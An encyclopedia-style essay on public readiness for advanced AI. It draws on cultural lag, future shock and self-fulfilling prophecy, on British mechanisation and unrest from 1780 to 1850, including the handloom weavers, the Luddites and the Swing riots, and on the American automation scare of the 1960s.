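# Public readiness and social disruption during the transition to advanced AI

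## What readiness and disruption mean, and where the ideas came from

Public readiness for advanced AI is the ability of people and institutions to see a disruption coming, absorb it and adapt to it. Advanced AI here means systems that can do much of what skilled people do, including working with little supervision. The transition is the period in which such systems spread through workplaces, government and daily life, before institutions have adjusted to them. Social disruption is the harm people suffer in that period if they lose the jobs, routines, status or rules they rely on faster than replacements appear.

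Most of the trouble comes from AI spreading faster than laws and people can adapt. A company can release a new model to millions of people within months of training it. A legislature may need several years to pass a law, and the courts several more to settle what it means. Training for a new occupation also takes years, and people who have built a career on one skill are slow to change the habits and expectations that came with it. Writers were worrying about technology outpacing society a century before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and much of the vocabulary in today's arguments comes from them.

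### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named this mismatch "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. When an invention changes the material culture, the adaptive culture changes later, sometimes decades later. During this lag, people live under rules suited to conditions that no longer exist.

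Ogburn's most detailed example is the American law on industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools on farms and in small workshops, under a master who knew them, accidents were few. The common law of negligence, under which a court looked for the person at fault and made him pay, worked tolerably well. Accidents multiplied with powered machinery and railways, but the courts excused employers if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if he had been careless himself, or if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Workmen's compensation, which pays the injured person according to the injury and without a lawsuit, suited the new conditions much better. Ogburn dated the need for it to between 1850 and 1870 and its arrival to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He also estimated that, if the accident rates of the 1910s had held from 1870 to 1910, about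 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in that period, and nine million injuries disabled a man for four weeks or more.

The weak point is the starting date, because Ogburn had to judge when the states *should* have passed their laws. He had no accident statistics for the early period, so he based this judgement on figures for industrial employment, iron, coal and railways. C. Wright Mills, another American sociologist, complained in 1959 that talk of lag presents an opinion about what ought to have changed as if it were a fact about time. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, and many intellectuals kept using it after critics had shown how subjective it was.

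Ogburn allowed that adaptation could come before the material change or at the same time, but he thought this would take an unusual amount of planning, prediction and control. People who want a society to prepare for AI are asking for this exception to the usual lag.

### Future shock

Ogburn's lag is between different parts of a society. He also asked whether human beings, biologically much the same as in the last ice age, could keep up with modern life, but he left open whether civilisation suited human nature better or worse than hunting did. Alvin Toffler took a firmer position in *Future Shock* (1970). A journalist by background, he had coined the phrase in a 1965 article for the magazine *Horizon*, and he used it for the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time". He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where the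 familiar cues no longer work, but future shock affects people who have stayed in their own society. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) lists anxiety, apathy, illness and violence among the symptoms. Toffler added to Ogburn's ideas the claim that people can respond only so fast, so rapid change does harm whatever its direction, and even a run of improvements could make them ill.

Toffler had spent five years visiting universities and laboratories and had interviewed, by his own account, hundreds of experts. He also drew on the work of Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, whose Life-Change Units Scale measures the rate of change in a person's life, according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of the book. But a scale of this kind counts events such as a bereavement or a new job. Even if high scores go with illness, that is far from showing that technological change is making a whole society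 sick. Toffler admitted that he had found no adequate theory of adaptation, that he used anecdote and impression where hard data were missing, and that no medical index listed the disease he described.

Toffler's claim that change was accelerating is also in doubt. The futurist Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), points out that Toffler conceded there was no absolute way to measure change and relied instead on widespread agreement among scholars that it was speeding up. Toffler's evidence switches between three centuries of modern history and the two decades after the Second World War, and several of the trends soon leveled off. Growth in the rich countries slowed after 1970, and airliners stopped getting faster.

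An earlier objection goes deeper, I think because its author was an engineer of the very technology in question.

The note, also called *Future Shock* (1971), is unsigned, but it was probably written by John McCarthy, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, because it is stored in the laboratory's old computer files under the initials JMC. The author distinguishes the pace of technology from the pace at which technology changes how people live. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but it makes no difference to someone turning on a light. Electric light, telephones, cars, films and radio came into mass use between 1890 and 1930 and remade family life, courtship and the suburbs. The author thought nothing since had done as much, and blamed the stress of the late 1960s on social and political change that people mistook for technological change. The same distinction applies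 to AI, where a test score measures what a system can do but not how many lives it has changed.

Nobody has settled whether future shock is a real condition. A futurist writing in APF Compass thinks people proved more resilient than Toffler forecast, but acknowledges that there is a case for the opposite view.

### Future shock levels

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on superhuman AI and later one of the best-known people warning about it, turned Toffler's phrase into a scale. A person's future shock level is the most advanced set of technologies they can contemplate without alarm or giddy enthusiasm. The Foresight Institute, a think tank for nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, described the scale to its readers using "calm acceptance" as the test. It said that levels below your own seem boring and levels above it seem flaky.

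| Level | What a person at this level takes calmly | Whom Yudkowsky placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, journalists and politicians included |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, copying a mind into a computer | Transhumanists, who want to remake body and mind by technology |
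| 4 | Superhuman intelligence and the end of life as people know it | A very small group who expected this and welcomed it |

Yudkowsky meant the scale as a guide to which ideas to present to which people. He advised speakers to work out a listener's level and go about one level higher. Someone uneasy about virtual reality could probably hear about medical immortality, but talk of copying minds would frighten them. A jump of three or four levels risks provoking fear or outright hostility. The Foresight Institute called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread, and suggested friendlier wording of level 4 for newcomers.

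This was a rule of thumb, not based on any survey or experiment. It also assumed that topics would reach the public roughly in order of strangeness, but human-level AI (level 3) became a subject of ordinary conversation while medical immortality (level 2) was still fiction. More important for readiness, a commenter in the forum discussion *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* noticed that a shock level describes a person's emotional reaction much more than their beliefs. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month will become less afraid, even though the drop is just as long.

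### Does technology set the terms?

Ogburn, Toffler and Yudkowsky all start from the idea that technology arrives and people adjust. Critics call this technological determinism. The strong form holds that technology develops by its own logic and determines social change. The weaker form holds that society also influences technology, but that technology has the greater influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) raises this objection against recent accounts of AI risk, and it also applies to the older ideas. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Investors, unions, regulators and customers all influence that decision and what inventors build next.

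Ogburn's own accident figures support the critics. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, but most American states did not do so until the 1910s. Courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Courts and legislatures account for much of the thirty-year gap between industrial countries, which machinery alone cannot explain.

The objection also has limits. Jedlička grants that physical and energy constraints will limit AI regardless of what people think of it, and that determinists are good at finding such constraints. And telling a worker whose employer has already bought the machine that society could have chosen differently does little to help them.

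### When expectations change events

Another line of thought starts from people's beliefs. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, builds on a sentence by his older colleague W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The standard illustration of this idea, known as the Thomas theorem, is a bank run, in which the belief that a bank is about to fail becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Customers hear the rumour and rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of it out and cannot pay everyone at once, so it fails, even if it was sound when the rumour began.

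Something similar could happen with AI and work. If firms expected AI to do a junior programmer's job within two years and stopped hiring juniors now, the jobs would disappear before any system could do them, and students who saw this would choose other subjects. Jedlička remarks that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less, politically, than whether the public thinks it did. His "social singularity" is the extreme case, in which the expectation of superhuman AI upends society before the technology exists. Alarm can also make a prediction false, if it leads to laws that prevent the outcome people feared.

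The theorem applies only to outcomes that depend on what people do. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expectations cannot give an existing AI model an ability it lacks, though they can raise the money to train the next one. Hiring, investment, study and legislation all depend on what people expect, so warning the public about AI also slightly changes what the public has to prepare for.

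### Concern is not readiness

People's worry about AI, their knowledge of what it can do, their support for government policies and their means of coping with job loss can vary independently, so a poll in which most people worry about AI does not show that the public is getting ready. A call-centre worker may worry about AI without knowing which of her tasks a current system can do. She may know that and still oppose a government retraining scheme because she doubts that it leads to a job. Or she may support the scheme but have no savings to live on while she retrains. A colleague who has never thought about AI may get through a layoff comfortably because he has a second trade and a paid-off house.

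So concern, knowledge, support for a policy and capacity to cope need separate evidence. Polls can measure the first three. Researchers need other instruments to measure capacity, which lies partly in households and partly in institutions, such as an unemployment office that can still pay on time when claims triple. The accident laws again show that people can understand a problem and support a policy without having the capacity to cope. By the early twentieth century, reformers understood that the old rules failed injured workers, and New York had passed a law to widen employers' liability, but insurers there still paid out on only about one in eight reported injuries.

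### The pace of AI in late 2026

By most technical measures, AI was improving very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full. When the puzzles were released that month, the best AI score was about 0.5%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).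 Businesses were changing much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

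## Machines and unrest in Britain, 1780 to 1850

Britain was the first country to mechanise industry on a large scale, and for about half a century the average worker gained little from it. In 1845 the German socialist Friedrich Engels published a book on the English working class that described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen later named the period "Engels' pause".

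Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which is the wage adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%, with no real wage growth at all from 1800 to 1830. Over the next 60 years the real wage grew faster, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%.

### Why wages stalled

In Allen's explanation, the inventions of the late eighteenth century made it profitable to spend heavily on mills and engines. Towns also needed houses and streets for the workers moving there. Employers could not easily replace this capital with more workers. Allen put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms swap labour and capital, at about 0.2, so a 10% change in their relative cost shifted the mix by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% a year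 to more than 20%.

Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for further investment had to come from property owners. Allen estimated that capitalists invested 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents:

investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share

By Allen's calculation, the investment rate rose from 7.5% around 1780 to 9.3% by 1840, as profits grew from about 23% to 38.5% of national income and rents fell from 21% to 12.5%. By the middle of the century investors had built enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. If Allen is right, the squeeze on wages financed the investment that later allowed them to rise.

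Allen tested this by rerunning the model with parts of the history removed. Without the faster technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. When he removed population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. The model also gets the timing of the turn roughly right, although Allen fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but other historians blame the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. The model's fit without these events does not show that they were harmless.

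### The dispute over the wage figures

The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein's wage series and is at the low end of the estimates. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, notes that Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf get 35% for the same 60 years, and Gregory Clark gets 46.5%. Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than Allen does, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that even Clark's wage series contains a pause, though a milder one. He adds that Clark relied on rents for new lettings, which inflation had then pushed above the average, and so overestimated national income in 1801 and underestimated later growth.

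Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage series, but he still disputes Allen's account. He puts the growth of output per worker at about 38%, not 46%. His main objection is about which prices to compare wages with. The prices of food, rent and clothing matter most to workers, but calculating labour's share of national income requires the prices of everything the country produces, and British manufactures were getting much cheaper. Measured that way, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, close to the 44% rise in output per worker. Labour's share in 1840 comes out at 59%, compared with 49% in Allen's figures. Profits did take a larger share of national income over the period, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

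Crafts adds that the population was growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. He estimates that such growth would have cut real wages in that economy by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result.

Crafts's account of how income was divided is more convincing than Allen's, because he had annual price data that Allen lacked. But his figures do much less to show that living standards improved. In his table, average earnings bought less than 5% more in 1830 than in 1800. A labourer who compared his life with his father's would have noticed how small the gain was, but would not have known what wages might have been with fewer births.

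### The handloom weavers

Averages also obscure the people who lost most. The best-documented of them are the cotton weavers who worked handlooms in their own cottages. Machines had at first made these weavers prosperous.

Early in the eighteenth century, it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. By about 1795, powered machines had cut this to 300 hours. The women who had spun at home lost their work. But the cheap yarn still had to be woven, and no machine could yet do this profitably. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. From 1793 to 1817, they earned on average 93% more than they would have if the earlier ratio of their pay to building labourers' pay had held.

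Handweavers' high earnings made it worth replacing them with machines. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 was slower than a good handweaver, making 35 passes of the shuttle a minute compared with 65. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women to operate it, who were paid less. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one woman mind two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had still been earning their old, lower wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, which engineers achieved only around 1820. Evidence from the Irish linen industry supports his argument. Wages there were low, and manufacturers kept using handlooms until the Famine of the 1840s made labour scarce.

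| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid the weaver for each finished piece. In effect, the weaver received what was left of the cloth's price after the yarn and the manufacturer's other costs were covered, so a modest fall in that price could ruin him. In Allen's figures, a standard piece sold for about 300 old pence in the good years. A price of 245 pence, only 18% lower, would have wiped out the weaver's premium and roughly halved his income. A weaver could make up for a lower rate by working longer, but that put more cloth on the market. Weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 by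 1830.

Acemoglu and Johnson find that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, but in 1820 power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth, so they cannot explain all of the fall. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and thousands had taken it up when it paid well. Overcrowding and wartime disruption of trade probably caused much of the early fall in wages, and the power loom then made recovery impossible.

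Handloom weavers stayed in their trade even though building labourers earned three or four times as much by the middle of the century. One reason, according to an article in Diplomatic Courier, was that the weaving factories needed few workers and the rest of the economy created too few well-paid jobs until railway building took off in the 1830s. Weavers also disliked the factories, where they would have lost control over their own hours. Age must have mattered too, since a man of 50 who had woven since childhood was poorly suited to carrying bricks.

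After riots against spinning machines in 1779, expanding trade quickly absorbed the displaced workers, and many economists came to assume that this would always happen. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which he saw from Parliament, probably persuaded him, though no document proves it. Employers hire according to what one more worker adds to output, and a machine can reduce that even as it raises output per head. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the different outcomes for spinners and weavers by the growth of other trades. Mechanised spinning created a huge demand for weaving, but when weaving was mechanised, no other trade was growing fast enough to absorb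 the weavers.

### The Luddites

Textile workers had few lawful ways to defend their pay. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, and in 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers. In March 1811, amid a trade slump and rising bread prices, stocking knitters in the villages around Nottingham began breaking into workshops and smashing knitting frames. They signed their threats as Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed.

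These men objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired people without an apprenticeship and cut rates. They were not resisting a new invention, since the knitting frame was more than 200 years old, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed price. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". The protest changed as it spread north in 1812. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames that did replace them, and crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms.

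The government sent some 12,000 soldiers into the affected counties, a larger force than Wellington had first taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill. That April armed croppers failed to storm a mill at Rawfolds, in Yorkshire, and others shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Seventeen men were hanged in January 1813 after trials before a special court at York. The attacks died out after a large raid on a lace factory in Loughborough in 1816.

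Parliament did nothing to protect the trades. In 1813 and 1814 it repealed the old laws that let magistrates fix wages and required workers to serve an apprenticeship, which many textile workers had wanted it to enforce. Some Nottingham employers raised pay for a while, but the croppers' trade disappeared. Protesters turned to demanding the vote, which fewer than one man in ten had. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The event became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

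### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Bread prices, war and politics also contributed to the unrest, so none of this proves that machines caused it. The best evidence that they did comes from the countryside. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, again named after an imaginary leader. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including machine-breaking, arson and attacks on the authorities. Rioters often targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from the husk. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by doing this by hand with a flail. A horse-driven machine did the work of about five men.

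In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth set out to measure how far threshing machines caused the riots. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine, and added machines recorded in government farming surveys. They matched these machines to an existing database of the riots, covering 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in parishes without one.

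A correlation like this could understate the machines' effect on rioting if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or overstate it if something else, such as local poverty, encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth needed something that influenced whether farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots.

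The argument fails if soil affected riots other than through the machines. Clay and non-clay parishes were similar in population density, occupations and spending on the poor. More importantly, they had similar levels of unrest before 1830, and a difference appeared only once the machines had spread. But wheat farming may have shaped rural life in other ways, for instance by leaving more men idle in winter. The earlier record is also thin, with 679 usable incidents in more than 70 years. Still, anyone proposing another explanation would have to show why soil began to matter only after the machines spread.

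The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra incidents, compared with an average of 0.31 incidents per parish. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra incidents per machine, which is too large to take literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in the advertisements. Each recorded machine therefore stands for many unrecorded ones, which inflates the estimated effect per machine.

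Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because labourers near a town could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which the poor once kept a cow. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they only suggest that people rioted more where they had nothing else to live on, but that pattern fits the weavers' story well.

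The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The courts carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. An earlier discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. This finding deserves less weight because the abstract of the published article leaves it out.

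### Polanyi's double movement

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi offered a general theory of such conflicts in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He described a "double movement" in which reformers extend the market until it governs even labour and land, which nobody produces for sale. This exposes people to sudden ruin, and a countermovement then demands protection from the state. Weston, in *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition*, counts trade unions, labour law, public education and social insurance among the countermovement's results, and stresses that they came after the damage. This delay resembles Ogburn's cultural lag, except that Polanyi expected a political fight over the adjustment.

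| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | First factory act | Capped apprentices' working day in cotton mills at 12 hours; little enforcement |
| 1819 | Cotton mills act | Banned children under nine from cotton mills; no inspectors |
| 1824–25 | Repeal of the Combination Acts | Made unions legal, within narrow limits |
| 1832 | Reform Act | Gave the vote to much of the middle class, but to few workers |
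| 1833 | Factory Act | Limited children's hours in textile mills and created inspectors |
| 1834 | New Poor Law | Aimed to deny the able-bodied poor any help outside a workhouse |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | Limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Gave the vote to many working men in towns |

Protection followed the factories, as Polanyi said it would, but it overlapped with the spread of markets. Parliament passed weak factory laws from 1802 onwards while it was still removing older safeguards. In 1833 it sent inspectors into the mills, and in 1834 it passed a new Poor Law that made unemployment much harsher. Polanyi dated a true labour market from 1834, because parishes had topped up low wages until then. The new Poor Law came four years after the Swing riots. It may have been a response to rural distress, but it was not the one the rioters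 wanted.

The theory also explains little about who gets protection. The factory acts covered children first and then women, but they did not cover men who wove at home. In 1835 Parliament rejected a bill to set minimum rates for handloom weavers, and in 1841 a royal commission advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

Mill workers gained legal protection before most of them could vote. Landowners and middle-class reformers passed the laws of 1833 and 1847 under pressure from these workers, and some of the landowners welcomed the chance to hurt the manufacturers. Unrest also affected who could vote. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the Swing riots to the Reform Act of 1832. Polanyi's term "society" is too vague for these shifting alliances, and his theory cannot predict when one will form.

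### How long relief took, and what may differ elsewhere

Relief came too late for most of the people who needed it. Average real wages began to rise steadily around 1840. By then, a weaver who was 20 when his earnings peaked in 1805 would have been about 55, and his trade was collapsing. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, but elderly weavers seldom became clerks or shopkeepers.

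Crafts warns against using the period as a model for AI. Productivity grew by well under 1% a year before 1830, and steam power contributed almost nothing to that growth until later. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. A technology that spread through many occupations at once could displace people much faster. It might also create far more wealth to compensate them, whereas Britain had little to share in 1820.

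The mechanization of threshing was unusually harsh. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, and the machines created no skilled jobs to replace it, since women and boys could run them. Caprettini and Voth point out that later changes displaced telephone operators or secretaries more gradually and affected fewer people.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from a technology when it creates new tasks for them and they have the power to bargain. Before 1824, British workers could not legally form a union, and hardly any could vote. Workers in today's democracies can do both, and most have some unemployment insurance. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth describes welfare systems as part of a deal in which society accepts new machines as long as people do not lose too much. England already had poor relief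 when labourers in Kent began breaking machines in 1830. In some counties it was among the most generous in Europe, but by then it was under heavy strain.

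## The American automation scare of the 1960s

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that computers and automatic machinery would put factory and office workers out of work, as the power loom had done to Britain's handloom weavers. Unemployment had crept up for most of a decade, and some well-known scientists and writers expected it to keep rising until industry needed hardly any workers. Congress paid for retraining and set up a national commission on automation. By the time the commission reported, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4% and economists had begun to worry about inflation instead.

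### What alarmed people

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress traced the fear of automation to the years after the Korean War. Unemployment rose in each recession and never returned to its earlier level in the recovery that followed. It was 2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 5.6% in 1960. Another recession pushed the average for 1961 to 6.7%.

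Machines were an obvious possible cause of job losses, since manufacturers were automating their machine tools and offices were moving their bookkeeping to computers. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Even after two good years, factories in early 1966 had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Mainstream researchers shared some of the worry. *On the explosion of automation* (1964), a short paper from RAND, a research institute best known for its defence work, predicted that automation would remove many industrial jobs and that the people who lost them would need retraining.

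### The Triple Revolution

The most radical forecast came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March, with copies to the Secretary of Labor and the leaders of both parties in Congress. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, the poverty writer Michael Harrington, the *Scientific American* publisher Gerard Piel, and two leaders of the student left, Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin. The three revolutions were in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation", but most of the memorandum was about cybernation, the committee's word for joining computers to self-regulating machines.

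In an industrial economy, most people can buy things because they or someone in their family has a job. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution thought cybernation was breaking this link. When a machine replaces a worker, output goes up but the worker loses his wage. He lives on benefits and buys little, so other firms sell less and need fewer workers. The country could then have idle factories alongside people who lacked what those factories could make. The committee believed military and space spending, about a tenth of national output, was hiding how far this had gone.

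The signers had figures to support this. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and a new machine might cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Unemployment was about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers. The official count showed four million people out of work, but the signers estimated that more than eight million wanted jobs, because the count left out many who had stopped looking.

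They mainly proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right, whether or not anyone in the family worked, to replace unemployment insurance and relief. For the transition they also wanted at least $2 billion a year in public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, 100,000 extra teachers trained annually, and government licensing to regulate the speed of automation. They did not want to stop automation, because they thought it could end poverty. Two signers, the economist Robert Theobald and the Detroit car worker James Boggs, added a note saying that the transition programme suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance.

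In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) called the change "something completely new", but three years of fast productivity growth were not enough to establish a sharp break with the past. Output per hour usually rises quickly after a recession, as firms bring idle equipment back into use. The commission later put the trend for 1947 to 1965 at 3.2% a year.

### Retraining the displaced

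Congress had already acted on a milder version of the same fear. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy told Congress that large-scale unemployment in a period of prosperity would be intolerable. Four days later he sent it a bill that became the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Kremen writes in *MDTA*, a history of the act, that it was hailed as the first major workforce law since 1946. It was meant to retrain thousands of workers who had lost their jobs to automation and other technical change, on the assumption that jobs were available but these workers lacked the skills for them.

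It was hard to find out whether the training courses worked. Many early evaluators compared trainees' earnings before and after training, but people tend to enrol just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low. Suppose a machinist who normally makes $5,000 a year loses his job, makes $2,000 that year, takes a course and then makes $4,500. By this comparison, the course raised his earnings by $2,500, although he might have found the same job without it.

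Main (1966), in *A Nationwide Evaluation of M.D.T.A. Institutional Job Training Programs*, made a fairer comparison, between people who had taken the classroom courses and people who had been unemployed at about the same time but had not trained. The trainees later found more full-time work, but there was no evidence that their jobs paid better. Even this comparison may overstate the benefits of the courses, since people who sign up for training may be more determined to work than those who do not.

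The commission was more enthusiastic and cited studies in which the economic gains alone covered the cost of the training. Other economists grew more doubtful as they examined the methods, and by the late 1970s many agreed that they knew very little for certain about the effect on earnings. The economists Ashenfelter and Card later estimated that the training programme that replaced this one in the 1970s raised men's earnings by about $300 a year and women's by more, but the figure for men depended on an assumption about when people decided to enrol.

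Retraining probably helped somewhat, but it was never large enough in scale to deal with mass unemployment. In 1966 the commission still called the programme experimental in size. Trainees' allowances were much smaller, relative to wages, than in Europe, and some states did not let people train while they drew unemployment benefit.

### The commission's explanation

Congress created the commission in August 1964 and asked it to look ten years ahead. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the auto workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter" of technological unemployment, and remarked that only two members were economists.

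The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They agreed that new technology strongly influenced who lost a job, and where, but they thought the total number of people out of work depended mainly on how much consumers, firms and the government were spending.

Their reasoning was mostly arithmetic. If each hour of work produces more, the same output needs fewer hours. If the labour force is also growing, the economy needs still more output to employ everyone, unless people work shorter hours:

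growth in output needed to hold unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked

The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year over the next five years, and the labour force by 1.9%. Working hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the American economy had seldom grown by more than 3.5% a year for long. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.6% a year, and unemployment fell.

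"The Triple Revolution" similarly estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year, or roughly 5%, to keep unemployment from rising. Unlike the commission, it concluded from recent years that no government could make spending grow that fast. But Johnson had signed a large tax cut on 26 February 1964, less than four weeks before the memorandum was sent to him, and the tax cut had not yet had time to work.

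Ben Seligman, another of the signers, made a better argument against relying on demand. In his Commentary article *Automation and the State*, he pointed out that output had sometimes grown by up to 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Steel, cars, clothing and food processing were mature industries, and he doubted that they could ever sell enough to need their old workforces again. If he was right, extra spending would create jobs for engineers but not for labourers.

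The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers most wanted at the front. Employers hire from the front until they have enough people. Workers with little schooling wait at the back, and so do Black workers, partly because of discrimination. When spending is weak, they are left without jobs, even if they could do the work. When spending rises, employers have to hire from further back in the queue.

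These two accounts predict different effects from a boom, and the tax cut made it possible to compare them. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those with only a high-school diploma, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. This is good evidence for the queue account. The official rate leaves out people who had given up looking for work, but Seligman's account gave no reason to expect the least educated to gain most.

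### What the commission recommended

The commissioners wanted the government to bring unemployment down to 3.5% or less by the start of 1967. They proposed that it act as an employer of last resort for people whom employers still passed over, starting with about 500,000 jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar services, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. They also recommended two years of free public education beyond high school, a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and a permanent program to help families who wanted to leave declining areas. They wanted to raise unemployment insurance, which paid about 35% of a worker's former earnings, compared with more than 50% in most of the European countries they looked at.

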